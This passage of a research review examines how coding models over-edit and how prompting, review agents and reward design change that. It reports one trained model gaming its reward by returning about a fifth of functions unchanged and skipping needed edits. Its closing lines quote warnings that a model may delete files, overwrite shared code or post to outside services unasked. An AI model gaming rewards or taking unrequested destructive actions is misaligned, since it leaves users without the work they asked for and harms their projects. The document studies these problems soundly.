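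*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a method with three agents. The main agent writes a plan or a patch, a reviewer comments on it, and a critic checks the reviewer's comments. The main agent makes changes only after the reviewer and the critic have discussed the comments and reached agreement. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code resolved 75.2% of issues with this method and 71.6% without it, but the method used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

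In one case, astropy-14182, the review made the result worse. The issue asked for a `header_rows` option in the astronomy library Astropy, for writing tables in a particular text format. Without the review, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. In the run with the review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic didn't object that this was out of scope. The main agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting, and the resulting 32-line patch failed.

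Qiu and Gill attribute the failure to these extra changes, but they don't report removing them and rerunning the tests. The reviewer's concern may have been reasonable, since users often need to read back the tables they write. The agent could have failed because it implemented the change badly, not because the change was unnecessary.

Review had the opposite effect on an issue in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The bug was that clearing a chart also erased settings that hide some of its labels. Without review, the agent wrote a 45-line patch that restored the settings after they were erased, and it failed. With review, the critic noticed that the reviewer had missed the underlying cause. The main agent then wrote a patch of about 20 lines that changed the code erasing the settings, and it passed.

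These two cases don't show whether review usually makes patches longer or shorter, and the study doesn't report average patch lengths. The cases do suggest that the reviewer's instructions matter. In the programming-contest version of the method, the reviewer looks only for bugs, edge cases and logic errors, so its review doesn't cover code that works but isn't needed. Qiu and Gill propose a critic that also checks whether each suggestion is within the scope of the issue, but they haven't tested one.

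## How do training choices change the amount of code a model adds?

An instruction to keep the original code works only while it is in the prompt. Developers can try to make small edits the default through post-training, which shapes how a model responds to requests after it has learned from large amounts of text. When small open models were rewarded for repairs that passed the tests and changed little code, they made fewer unnecessary changes and usually fixed as many bugs as before or more. When they were rewarded only for passing the tests, their repairs became larger.

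### How post-training works

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with the answers they want, then adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. For bug fixing, an example might be a faulty function and its one-line repair.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. A pair might be a short repair and a long one that both pass the tests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

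In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The experiments below use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each request several times and the program compares each answer's score with the average for that request.

Developers can use any of these methods to train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of additional weights, while leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The adapter's rank determines its size, and a user can remove the adapter to restore the original model.

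### Teaching a small model to make small repairs

Zhu and colleagues measured over-editing by planting faults in working programs, and they used the same technique to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. For training, they planted one to ten faults in each of 4,141 programs from DeepCoder, a public collection of coding problems. They then tested the model on fault types from training and on 20 new types, such as swapping `break` with `continue` or `min` with `max`. The new types let them check whether the model had learned to make small repairs in general or only to undo the types of fault it was trained on.

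The researchers compared four training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning on exact repairs, which reverse the planted faults.
- Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own repairs. The model wrote eight repairs for each program and learned from the three smallest that passed the tests.
- DPO, which preferred the smallest passing repair to the largest passing one.
- Reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each program and a reward for small passing repairs.

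The last column of the table gives the score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Pass@1, seen faults | Excess, seen faults | Pass@1, new faults | Excess, new faults | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on exact repairs | 0.932 | 0.002 | 0.458 | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on own repairs | 0.782 | 0.100 | 0.780 | 0.107 | 25.7% |
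| DPO | 0.752 | 0.021 | 0.787 | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.046 | 0.782 | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Fine-tuning on exact repairs worked almost perfectly on faults seen in training, but the model fixed fewer than half the programs with new faults. Its average excess on new faults was tiny, but that average covers only the repairs that passed. Its general coding score also fell by almost half. The model seems to have learned to recognise and reverse particular faults at the expense of other skills.

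DPO and reinforcement learning fixed about the same number of programs with new faults, but their repairs differed in size. DPO's excess repair size rose from 0.021 on seen faults to 0.092 on new ones, while reinforcement learning's barely changed. Reinforcement learning was also the only method that didn't lower the general coding score.

This table has no row for the untrained model to show how much each method improved the repairs, but a second version of the experiment includes that baseline. It used exactly one fault per program in both training and testing. The untrained model had a Pass@1 of 0.745 and an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning reduced the excess to 0.024 and left Pass@1 almost unchanged at 0.753. DPO made even smaller repairs, with an excess of 0.013, but Pass@1 fell to 0.640.

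Reinforcement learning had twice as many attempts per program as the methods that learned from the model's own repairs, but the extra attempts don't explain its advantage. With only eight attempts, it still reached a Pass@1 of 0.763 and an excess of 0.030 on the new faults.

### A reward that ranks some working repairs below failures

The reward in the main experiment depends on whether the repair passes the tests and on its excess edit distance:

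```
passing repair:  r = 0.1 − excess
failed repair:   r = −0.2
```

In the earlier example of excess edit distance, Repair A replaced three tokens when one was enough, so its excess was 0.05 and its reward is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. Repair B rewrote most of the function and had an excess of 0.675, so its reward is 0.1 − 0.675 = −0.575. A passing repair with an excess of exactly 0.3 scores −0.2, the same as a failure, and one with a larger excess scores lower than a failure.

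Each repair's effect on training depends on how it compares with the model's other attempts. For example, a model might make four attempts at a program, with an average reward of −0.156.

| Attempt | Excess | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repair | 0 | 0.10 | +0.256 |
| Repair A | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.206 |
| Failed repair | – | −0.20 | −0.044 |
| Repair B | 0.675 | −0.575 | −0.419 |

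Training makes the exact repair and Repair A more likely. It discourages Repair B far more strongly than the failed repair, even though Repair B works. Most developers would prefer Repair B to the failed repair, since they can trim a bloated fix. The reward could also do harm on a difficult bug if the model's only passing attempts were large, by steering the model towards failing. The pass rates don't suggest that this happened often, probably because a planted fault always has a small repair.

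Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with parts of the reward removed or added. The table gives the results on new faults.

| Reward based on | Pass@1 | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.735 | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 0.775 | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 0.770 | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Tests and edit size | 0.782 | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The model that learned from tests alone had nearly four times the excess of the model with the full reward, and fixed slightly fewer programs. Rewarding only edit size worked surprisingly well. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their task design, in which a correct answer is always close to the faulty code. This would be less true of real bugs, where a small edit can easily be wrong. Including a complexity measure in the reward made the repairs worse, even by that measure. The researchers think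 it is too coarse for bugs this small.

### Adapters, larger models and real Java bugs

A small adapter produced most of the improvement. The excess on new faults was 0.166 with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest tested. It fell to 0.087 at rank 16 and 0.051 at rank 64, almost the same as when training adjusted all the weights. Pass@1 stopped improving at rank 16, where it was 0.805. The rank-64 adapter barely changed the general coding score.

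Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is mostly a stylistic preference rather than a new skill. The result fits that view but doesn't prove it, because adapters can also teach skills. In practice, a developer could load the adapter for repairs and remove it when a task calls for a broad rewrite.

The same training also worked on larger Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters. The excess fell steadily during training, while Pass@1 stayed level or rose.

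The researchers also tested the trained models on real bugs from Defects4J, a collection drawn from Java projects, to see whether the behavior held outside Python and planted bugs. They used only bugs confined to a single method (a function that belongs to a class).

| Model | Bugs fixed | Tokens edited | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
| 4B, after training | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
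| 14B, before training | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
| 14B, after training | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

After training, the models made smaller repairs in a language that the training hadn't covered, and they fixed about as many bugs as before. But they failed on more than 85% of the bugs, so the averages cover only a small and probably easy selection. A model that could fix harder bugs would face more cases where a broad change is justified, and this experiment doesn't show how the training would affect its repairs in those cases.

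### Rewarding only the tests

In the Qwen3 experiment, the model trained with the tests-only reward made large repairs, but without a matching figure for the untrained model, it's unclear whether the reward made them larger. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured their models before and after such training. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an older open model from Alibaba, on Python and on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

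Each model created its own training data by planting bugs in each correct program 32 times. The researchers kept the four versions that differed most from one another, then discarded any that still passed the tests. This produced more than 10,000 faulty programs in each language.

They then compared two rewards. The tests-only reward gave 1 for a correct repair and 0 for an incorrect one. The other, which they call edit-aware, subtracted a small penalty from correct repairs. For the 7B model on Python, it worked as follows:

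```
correct repair:    r = 1 − 0.05 × p
incorrect repair:  r = 0
```

The value of p lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when a repair changes more lines than the model's other correct repairs of the same program. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the model's attempts at that program are correct. A large correct repair therefore never scores below 0.95, whereas under Zhu and colleagues' reward it could score below a failure. The edit-aware reward also doesn't need a reference fix, so developers could use it on real bugs that have tests but no known minimal repair.

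Each table cell shows the share of attempts that were correct, then the share of correct repairs that changed no more lines than the reference fix. The second figure is one published rate divided by another.

| Model and language | Before training | Tests-only reward | Edit-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8%, 63% | 80.5%, 43% | 79.1%, 86% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3%, 70% | 89.8%, 53% | 91.2%, 90% |
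| 3B, Verilog | 45.9%, 74% | 47.9%, 39% | 52.6%, 71% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4%, 64% | 68.4%, 12% | 68.7%, 99% |

In all four cases, the tests-only reward increased the share of correct repairs but made those repairs more likely to be oversized. The edit-aware reward gave similar or better correctness with much smaller repairs. For the 3B model on Verilog, it prevented almost all of the growth in repair size but didn't make repairs smaller than they were before training.

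In one example, a function should round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The faulty version rounded halves the wrong way. The edit-aware model swapped the two rounding calls and kept everything else. The tests-only model wrote a new function that dropped the original's careful handling of text input and rounded negative halves incorrectly.

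The 7B model's nearly perfect result on Verilog probably overstates the benefit, because its training and test programs come from the same collection and language models planted the bugs in both. Training models on one language and testing them on the other is a stricter check. After tests-only training on Python, the share of correct Verilog repairs fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and the share of attempts that were both correct and no larger than the reference fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. With the edit-aware reward, correctness stayed stable in the other language and the repairs became more precise.

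The penalty has to be mild. When Ke and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 for the 7B model on Python, the share of correct repairs fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. Smaller edits can also make generation faster. Some systems save time by guessing that the model will copy the next stretch of the original code, then checking. With this technique, the edit-aware models produced code up to 15% faster than before training, while the tests-only models were up to 35% slower because they copied less.

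### When another model wrote the code

A developer may ask one model to edit code that another wrote, for example after switching tools. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how much code the editing model changes. They had five models write Rust functions from descriptions and kept the versions that passed the tests. Each model then applied changes from real pull requests to its own functions and to those of the other four.

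The researchers scored each edit from 0 to 1, where 0 was the smallest edit that any of the five models made on that task and 1 was the largest. For each of the four open models, they compared its edits to its own code with its edits to each of the other four models' code, which gave 16 comparisons. The model made smaller edits to its own code in 14 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Qwen3.5 35B, for example, averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on the others'. Claude Haiku 4.5, the closed model, showed no such pattern.

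The scores aren't fully comparable across models, because the models succeeded in writing different functions and were therefore tested on different tasks. The scores also measure the whole edit, not just the unnecessary part, and some functions may need larger changes than others. Some of the extra edits were plainly unnecessary, though. Olmo3 7B, a small open model, made a requested change to Qwen's code but also renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td`. This suggests that one source of over-editing is a model's tendency to impose its own conventions.

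Zhong and colleagues then trained Olmo3 7B, which made the largest edits, with reinforcement learning and an adapter. The reward is the product of two parts:

```
reward     = similarity × execution
similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size / developer's edit size)
execution  = 0.2 if the code builds
             + 0.4 × share of old tests passed
             + 0.4 × share of new tests passed
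```

The old tests are those the function passed before the edit, and the new tests are those it failed. Edit size is roughly the number of changed characters multiplied by the number of changed lines. A correct edit the same size as the developer's scores 1/1.33, or about 0.75.

This reward can favor doing nothing over making a correct edit. If the model returns the function unchanged and it still builds, the similarity is almost 1 and the execution score is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 because the old tests pass, so the total is about 0.6. A correct edit with three times the developer's edit size scores only 0.50. An edit reaches that size with only about 1.7 times as many changed characters and changed lines as the developer's.

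After training, Olmo3 7B returned about 20% of the functions unchanged. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it became more cautious when it couldn't carry out the request. It also skipped some easy but necessary changes. In one task, it had to replace the type `LexError` with `Reject`, but it left the old type in place and made an unrelated change.

Across all tasks, training cut the size of the model's edits by more than half, partly because the model left some functions unchanged or failed in other ways. On tasks where it succeeded both before and after training, its edits to the other models' code shrank by roughly a quarter to two fifths. The share of edits that passed every test rose from 12–20% to 18–25% on the other models' code, but fell from 24% to 20% on its own code, a difference of only three tasks.

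A prompt with strict rules for minimal edits had no consistent effect on Olmo3 7B. Small size alone doesn't explain this, because a shorter instruction to keep the original code consistently reduced excess edits in the Qwen2.5-Coder models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the smallest of which has only 0.5 billion parameters. Training may be most useful for models that don't respond reliably to prompting, the easier method.

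### Showing the model what to change and what to keep

A model might also make smaller repairs if it knew where the bug was. *Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaPatcher, a system that uses two models. The first marks the lines that probably contain the bug, using a record of how the variables changed during a failed test. The second uses those marks to repair the program.

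The system was trained on about 50,000 pairs of programs from programming contests. Each pair contains a failed submission and a later, successful one by the same person. The second model was also trained with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) intended to favour smaller changes. The table shows the share of programs repaired correctly and the share of lines in the new program that came from the original.

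| Set-up | Correct | Lines preserved |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama with ordinary fine-tuning | 28.1% | 51.2% |
| AdaPatcher with CodeLlama | 32.0% | 57.2% |
| The same without preference training | 32.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 62.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o, with bug locations from CodeLlama | 67.6% | 48.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked directly | 53.6% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with bug locations from CodeLlama | 53.2% | 61.2% |

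The preference training made almost no difference, probably because each pair set a small correct repair against a larger incorrect one. The model could learn to prefer the correct repair without learning anything about size. In the DPO experiment on Qwen3-4B, by contrast, both repairs in each pair passed the tests, so they differed mainly in size.

Providing the bug locations had a much larger effect. Even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers hadn't trained, preserved far more of the original code when they received them. This supports the explanation from the prompting experiment that models rewrite code partly because they haven't located the bug.

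Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to avoid unnecessary changes if it gives more weight to preserved code. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token in the corrected program equally, whether the token is part of the fix or copied from the original. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave the copied tokens more weight, which increased the training penalty for failing to reproduce them. It used 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs from programming exercises and contests, ordered from the smallest correction to the largest.

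In one Java bug, a loop stopped at the first unsuitable option instead of skipping it. The correct repair changes `break` to `continue`. After PAFT, the model made only that change, but after ordinary fine-tuning it also added an unnecessary check for missing or empty text.

Across two sets of Java bugs and three models, PAFT raised Pass@1 by up to 65.6% relative to ordinary fine-tuning and reduced the average edit distance by up to 32.6%. The starting rates can be low, though. With one model on Defects4J, PAFT fixed 10.1% of bugs and AdaPatcher 5.9%. PAFT also orders its examples differently from ordinary fine-tuning and learns from the prompt as well as the answer, so the gains don't come from the extra weight alone. Even so, its results suggest that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always fail as badly as it did for Zhu and colleagues. PAFT learned from a wider range of corrections than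 their short list of scripted faults.

### Side effects of training on edit instructions

Developers can also train a model to follow requests about code more closely. Aggarwal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits*, used language models to generate about 127,000 examples in eight programming languages. Each contains a piece of code, an improved version, and instructions for the edit. The instructions come in four styles, from a casual request of a sentence or two to a detailed description of the changes. A language model filtered out examples that scored poorly on criteria including whether the edit followed the instruction.

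This training teaches a model to carry out a requested edit, but it doesn't specifically teach the model to obey limits such as "use no external library" or "change nothing else". It is also likely to weaken a model's ability to write new code, as ordinary fine-tuning on the examples did. Using an adapter didn't prevent the loss, although the rank-64 adapter in Zhu and colleagues' experiment left general coding ability intact. The training method probably explains much of the difference, since Aggarwal and colleagues used supervised examples instead of reinforcement learning.

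The training method SeleKT adjusts all of a model's weights, but at regular intervals it keeps only the largest changes and resets every other weight to its original value. Training then continues, so the next round may keep changes to a different set of weights. Models trained this way improved at editing without losing their ability to write new code. The best of them, NextCoder-32B, outperformed GPT-4o on a difficult editing benchmark.

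### Where does the default habit come from?

Tests-only rewards are the explanation with the most direct support. They give a model no credit for preserving the original code, and a complete rewrite is one way to pass the tests. Ke and colleagues used the same starting model and training data for both rewards they compared, so the difference in repair size comes from the reward. But many of the models' correct repairs were already larger than necessary before this training, so the experiments show that tests-only rewards can strengthen this tendency, not that they created it.

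The examples used in earlier training may contribute too. Dai and colleagues point out that models learn from many pairs of a problem and its full solution, which could lead them to treat a repair request as a request to solve the problem again. Their results slightly support this. Ordinary fine-tuning on corrected programs raised CodeLlama's share of correct repairs from 10.7% to 28.1%, while the share of preserved lines fell from 55.0% to 51.2%. The drop is small, and a model that fixes more bugs may need to change more lines.

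People or models that rate answers during post-training could also encourage extra code if they mistake thoroughness for quality. The DPO results make this plausible, since a model that can learn from pairs of answers to prefer small repairs could presumably learn to prefer large ones. However, none of these six training studies tests this possibility. The preference pairs came from automatic measures of correctness and edit size rather than raters' judgments.

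The programmers who compared repairs for Zhu and colleagues preferred the smaller ones, but they were judging ease of review and faithfulness to the original, so their preference is only weak evidence against the explanation. Raters who see only the finished functions and choose the better answer might prefer one with input checks and detailed documentation. To test this, researchers could show raters the same pairs with and without the original code, then train one model on each set of choices.

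The experiments on small models show which training choices can change how much a model over-edits, but not which ones caused over-editing in commercial models. Those models differ widely in how much they rewrite, probably because their training used different rewards, examples or raters. A company could measure excess edit distance after each stage of training a single model to see when the unnecessary edits first appear.

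## Are larger, newer or reasoning models more restrained and more obedient?

Larger models usually follow stated instructions about code better than smaller models from the same family, but they don't reliably make smaller repairs. The effect of reasoning on repair size varies by model. Newer releases have become much more restrained in some families and less restrained in others.

### Do larger models make smaller repairs?

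Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Zhu and colleagues ran their planted-bug test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models with 0.5 billion (0.5B) to 32 billion parameters. The larger models generally fixed more bugs, but the average excess edit distance of the passing repairs rose from 0.108 at 14B to 0.127 at 32B. In a function of median length, that is an increase from about 12 surplus tokens to about 15.

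The difference is small, but a similar one appeared when the researchers ran the two models with prompts that didn't show the tests. They also ran two models from the newer Qwen3-Coder family the same way.

| Model | Pass@1, plain request | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the preservation instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 80.3% | 0.135 | 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 78.2% | 0.155 | 0.101 |
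| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 81.2% | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 77.2% | 0.220 | 0.138 |

Qwen3-Coder 480B has 16 times as many parameters as the 30B model, but it fixed fewer bugs and made larger repairs. The general-purpose Qwen3 models show the same pattern. The 14B model had an excess of 0.123, while the 235B model had 0.182 with reasoning on and 0.267 with it off.

The preservation instruction reduced the excess more for the larger model in each pair. The reductions were 35% and 37% for the two larger models and 27% and 30% for the two smaller ones. This may be partly because the larger models had more excess to cut. It is also consistent with size helping models follow stated limits more than it helps them infer unstated ones.

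The scores of very small models are misleading because the average covers only passing repairs. Suppose a small model fixes the 40 easiest of 400 bugs, with an average excess of 0.05. A large model makes the same 40 repairs and also fixes 280 harder bugs, with an average excess of 0.12 on those. Its average across all 320 is 0.11, so it appears to over-edit about twice as much. A fair comparison would use only the bugs that both models fixed, but the published figures by size include every bug each model fixed. The problem matters less for the 14B and 32B models, which fixed similar numbers of bugs.

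Other experiments, which tested models before any extra training, also show no consistent effect of size. On real Java bugs, the 14B Qwen3 model fixed twice as many as the 4B model, with almost the same excess. In the tests by Ke and colleagues, a larger share of correct Python repairs were small with the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder than with the 3B version, but the reverse was true in Verilog.

None of this shows that larger models are more restrained. The evidence that they are less restrained is also weak, because it comes from a few models by one company.

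### Do larger models follow instructions better?

The same Qwen2.5-Coder models followed instructions better as they grew. Yang and colleagues tested six sizes on IFEvalCode.

| Size | Code works, English questions | Follows instructions, English | Follows instructions, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| 1.5B | 13.2% | 11.4% | 13.7% |
| 3B | 16.7% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| 7B | 26.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
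| 14B | 28.6% | 17.9% | 19.6% |
| 32B | 29.9% | 20.7% | 22.0% |

The instruction-following score rises with each increase in model size in both languages. This includes the step from 14B to 32B, where unnecessary changes also increased in the bug-fix test. A larger model in the same family can therefore follow instructions better but show less restraint.

CIFE (Gunnu et al.) found similar gains in larger models. IBM's Granite 3.1 met every constraint in 17.7% of tasks at 2B parameters and 30.9% at 8B. Mistral's Mixtral did so in 21.5% of tasks at its smaller size and 41.2% at its larger one. Llama 3.1 8B reached 41.9%, compared with 58.6% for a 70B Llama model.

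Some model families improve little or not at all with size. On IFEvalCode's English questions, Granite-Coder models from 3B to 34B scored between 8.4% and 9.4%. DeepSeek-Coder scored 12.3% at both 6.7B and 33B, although the larger version wrote working code more often (27.3% versus 22.2%). With reasoning off, Qwen3 scored lower on the Chinese questions at 235B (20.9%) than at 14B (23.6%).

Size predicts instruction-following even less reliably across model families. In CIFE, Qwen3-8B met every constraint in 63.8% of tasks, more than the 70B Llama model, while DeepSeek-Coder 33B did so in only 35.8%.

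Training can matter as much as size. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on coding questions with explicit constraints. A language model wrote some of the questions around chosen constraints. For others, it wrote the question and code first, then listed constraints the code already met. The researchers kept only examples whose code passed tests for both correctness and the constraints. Fine-tuning raised the share of English answers that followed instructions from 20.7% to 34.2%, slightly more than the increase from 0.5B to 32B in the table. The gain on Chinese questions was about half as large. The same researchers designed the training data and the benchmark, and both use the same style of check, so the gain could be smaller on other benchmarks.

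### Does reasoning make repairs smaller?

Reasoning is easier to study than size because many developers let users switch it on and off in the same model. Zhu and colleagues tested 19 models both ways, although they could only set GPT-5's reasoning to minimal, not off. Each cell in the table gives the result with reasoning off, then on.

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the preservation instruction | Added complexity, plain request |
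|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.267 → 0.182 | 0.254 → 0.157 | 0.77 → 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.151 → 0.114 | 0.098 → 0.077 | 0.72 → 0.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.115 → 0.097 | 0.065 → 0.048 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 → 0.299 | 0.157 → 0.159 | 0.79 → 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 → 0.075 | 0.056 → 0.059 | 0.08 → 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.129 → 0.145 | 0.082 → 0.077 | 0.36 → 0.50 |
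| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.106 → 0.145 | 0.071 → 0.071 | 0.61 → 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 0.397 → 0.438 | 0.270 → 0.228 | 2.88 → 3.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 → 0.395 | 0.285 → 0.226 | 1.56 → 2.31 |

With the plain request, reasoning lowered the excess in 11 of the 19 models and raised it in eight. The average change was almost zero. Each model had one attempt per task, so many of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

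Reasoning also changed the kind of surplus code the models wrote. With reasoning on, Qwen 3.6 Plus made larger repairs but added almost no new branches or nesting. GPT-5.5's repairs stayed the same size and became more complex.

These averages have the same weakness as the comparison by size, since a model may fix different bugs with reasoning on. Zhu and colleagues therefore also compared some of the current models on only the bugs that each model fixed both with and without reasoning. With the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of them, with Claude Opus 4.7 a narrow exception. With the preservation instruction, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both measures and made DeepSeek V3.2 worse on both. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning isn't a reliable remedy for over-editing.

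Reasoning looks more useful when the user asks for restraint. With the preservation instruction, it lowered the excess in 12 of the 19 models, and the average reduction across all 19 was 0.014. The contrast is clearest in GPT-5.4, where reasoning made repairs larger with the plain request and smaller with the instruction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview showed the same reversal. However, most of the average reduction comes from four models (Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and reasoning slightly increased the excess in a few others.

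One possible explanation is that a reasoning model has more time to think of problems, such as missing input or the wrong data type. If the request sets no limit, the model may add code for each problem. If the request does set a limit, the model has more chances to notice that the extra code would exceed it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but researchers could look for evidence of it by reading the models' reasoning before large and small repairs.

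Anthropic's advice on Claude Opus 4.6 fits part of this explanation. Anthropic says the model explores more before acting than earlier models did, especially at higher effort settings, and may pursue several lines of research without being asked. It suggests lowering the effort if clearer instructions don't correct this. Lowering the effort may not reduce every kind of excess, however. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, it makes Opus 5 think less but doesn't reliably shorten its replies to the user.

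### Does reasoning help a model obey?

Studies disagree about whether reasoning helps a model follow stated instructions. Zhu and colleagues write that stronger reasoning can interact poorly with explicit constraints, citing two 2025 papers, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* by Fu, Gu and colleagues and *When Thinking Fails* by Li, Yu and colleagues. Both papers cover instruction following in general, so their results may not apply to code.

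In CIFE, by contrast, Gunnu and colleagues found that a version of Granite 3.3 8B that reasons before answering followed instructions better than the ordinary version. It met every constraint in 44.9% of tasks, against 39.3% for the ordinary version. It met both every constraint and the judge's standard for correctness in 20.0% of tasks, against 15.2%. With 1,000 tasks, these gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from a single small model.

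Gunnu and colleagues rely more on their result for o3-mini, a reasoning model that met every constraint far more often than GPT-4o. They describe o3-mini as having about 3.8 billion parameters and GPT-4o about 175 billion, and conclude that reasoning can matter more than size. But OpenAI hasn't published either number, and the paper gives no source for them. The two models also differ in much more than reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show why o3-mini followed instructions better.

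In IFEvalCode, turning on reasoning lowered the average instruction-following score on English questions for every Qwen3 model with usable results. The 14B model's score fell from 21.9% to 16.9%, although its code worked more often. This seems to contradict CIFE, but the published scores for each programming language make it doubtful that reasoning really made the models less obedient. Each cell in the table gives the share of English answers that followed the instructions, first without reasoning and then with it. The last row compares two DeepSeek models of the same size.

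| Model | PHP | Shell | Average of the other six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13% → 2% | 38% → 17% | 15.9% → 11.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20% → 4% | 53% → 17% | 17.0% → 19.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16% → 4% | 35% → 15% | 17.2% → 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 24% → 6% | 35% → 20% | 19.2% → 20.6% |

For the three larger entries, nearly all the loss occurs in PHP and Shell. Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek do slightly better with reasoning in the other six languages. Only the 4B model gets clearly worse in most languages.

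On the Chinese questions, every Qwen3 model followed the instructions in fewer than 8% of answers with reasoning on. Turning reasoning on lowered the 235B model's rate from 20.9% to 2.6%, even though the share of its code that worked rose from 27.3% to 31.7%. OpenAI's o4-mini, another reasoning model, followed the instructions in 42% of its PHP answers to the Chinese questions but in none of its JavaScript answers.

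The scores drop to nearly zero in a few languages, whereas a less obedient model should do worse in most of them. A more likely cause is that some of the checking programs reject the format in which reasoning models return their answers. Yang and colleagues don't discuss these drops. Until someone inspects the failed answers, the benchmark is poor evidence that reasoning makes larger models worse at following instructions.

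Reasoning therefore probably helps a little with following stated constraints on code. The evidence is thin, and consists of the Granite comparison and the better results of the preservation instruction on several reasoning models. A stronger test would run a current model at several levels of reasoning effort and use programs to check the same explicit constraints each time.

### Are newer models more restrained than the ones they replace?

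Zhu and colleagues tested several generations of some model families on the same 400 bugs. The table lists releases from oldest to newest, with results for the plain request with reasoning off, or at its minimum for GPT-5.

| Family | Releases | Excess | Pass@1, first and last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5, 4, 4.6 | 0.278, 0.151, 0.101 | 74.0%, 87.8% |
| GLM | 4.5, 5, 5.1 | 0.188, 0.097, 0.109 | 80.5%, 85.8% |
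| GPT | 4.1, 5, 5.4, 5.5 | 0.310, 0.397, 0.327, 0.299 | 73.8%, 80.8% |
| Kimi | K2.5, K2.6 | 0.140, 0.152 | 77.0%, 84.0% |
| DeepSeek | V3, V3.1, V3.2 | 0.201, 0.235, 0.275 | 80.0%, 77.5% |

The excess in Claude Sonnet's repairs fell by almost two thirds over three releases, while it fixed more bugs. DeepSeek's excess rose with each release, and it ended up fixing slightly fewer bugs. OpenAI's models became less restrained with GPT-5 and then improved, but GPT-5.5 was only slightly more restrained than GPT-4.1. Kimi K2.6 fixed many more bugs than K2.5, but its repairs were no smaller, so a model that gets better at fixing bugs doesn't necessarily become more restrained.

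The trend also depends on the task. In SlopCodeBench, Claude Opus 4.7's code was about as eroded as Claude Opus 4.6's. The later leaderboard scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra may not be strictly comparable with the original ones, but they show no improvement as large as Claude Sonnet's on bug fixes.

Newer models generally follow explicit instructions better, though the gains vary. Claude Sonnet 4 did far better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on CODEALIGNBENCH. Granite 3.3 8B met every constraint in 39.3% of CIFE tasks, up from 30.9% for Granite 3.1 8B. But on IFEvalCode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.6 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in English and 1 point lower in Chinese.

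### What do developers say about their own models?

Model developers can see how their models behave with many users and on long tasks, but their prompting guides mostly describe tendencies without saying how often they occur. A guide may also warn about a behavior because users complained about it, rather than because the model does it more than others. The guides therefore help identify problems, but they can't establish which model is most restrained.

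Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody asked for. It also warns that, without guidance, Opus 4.6 may delete files, overwrite shared versions of the code or post to outside services.

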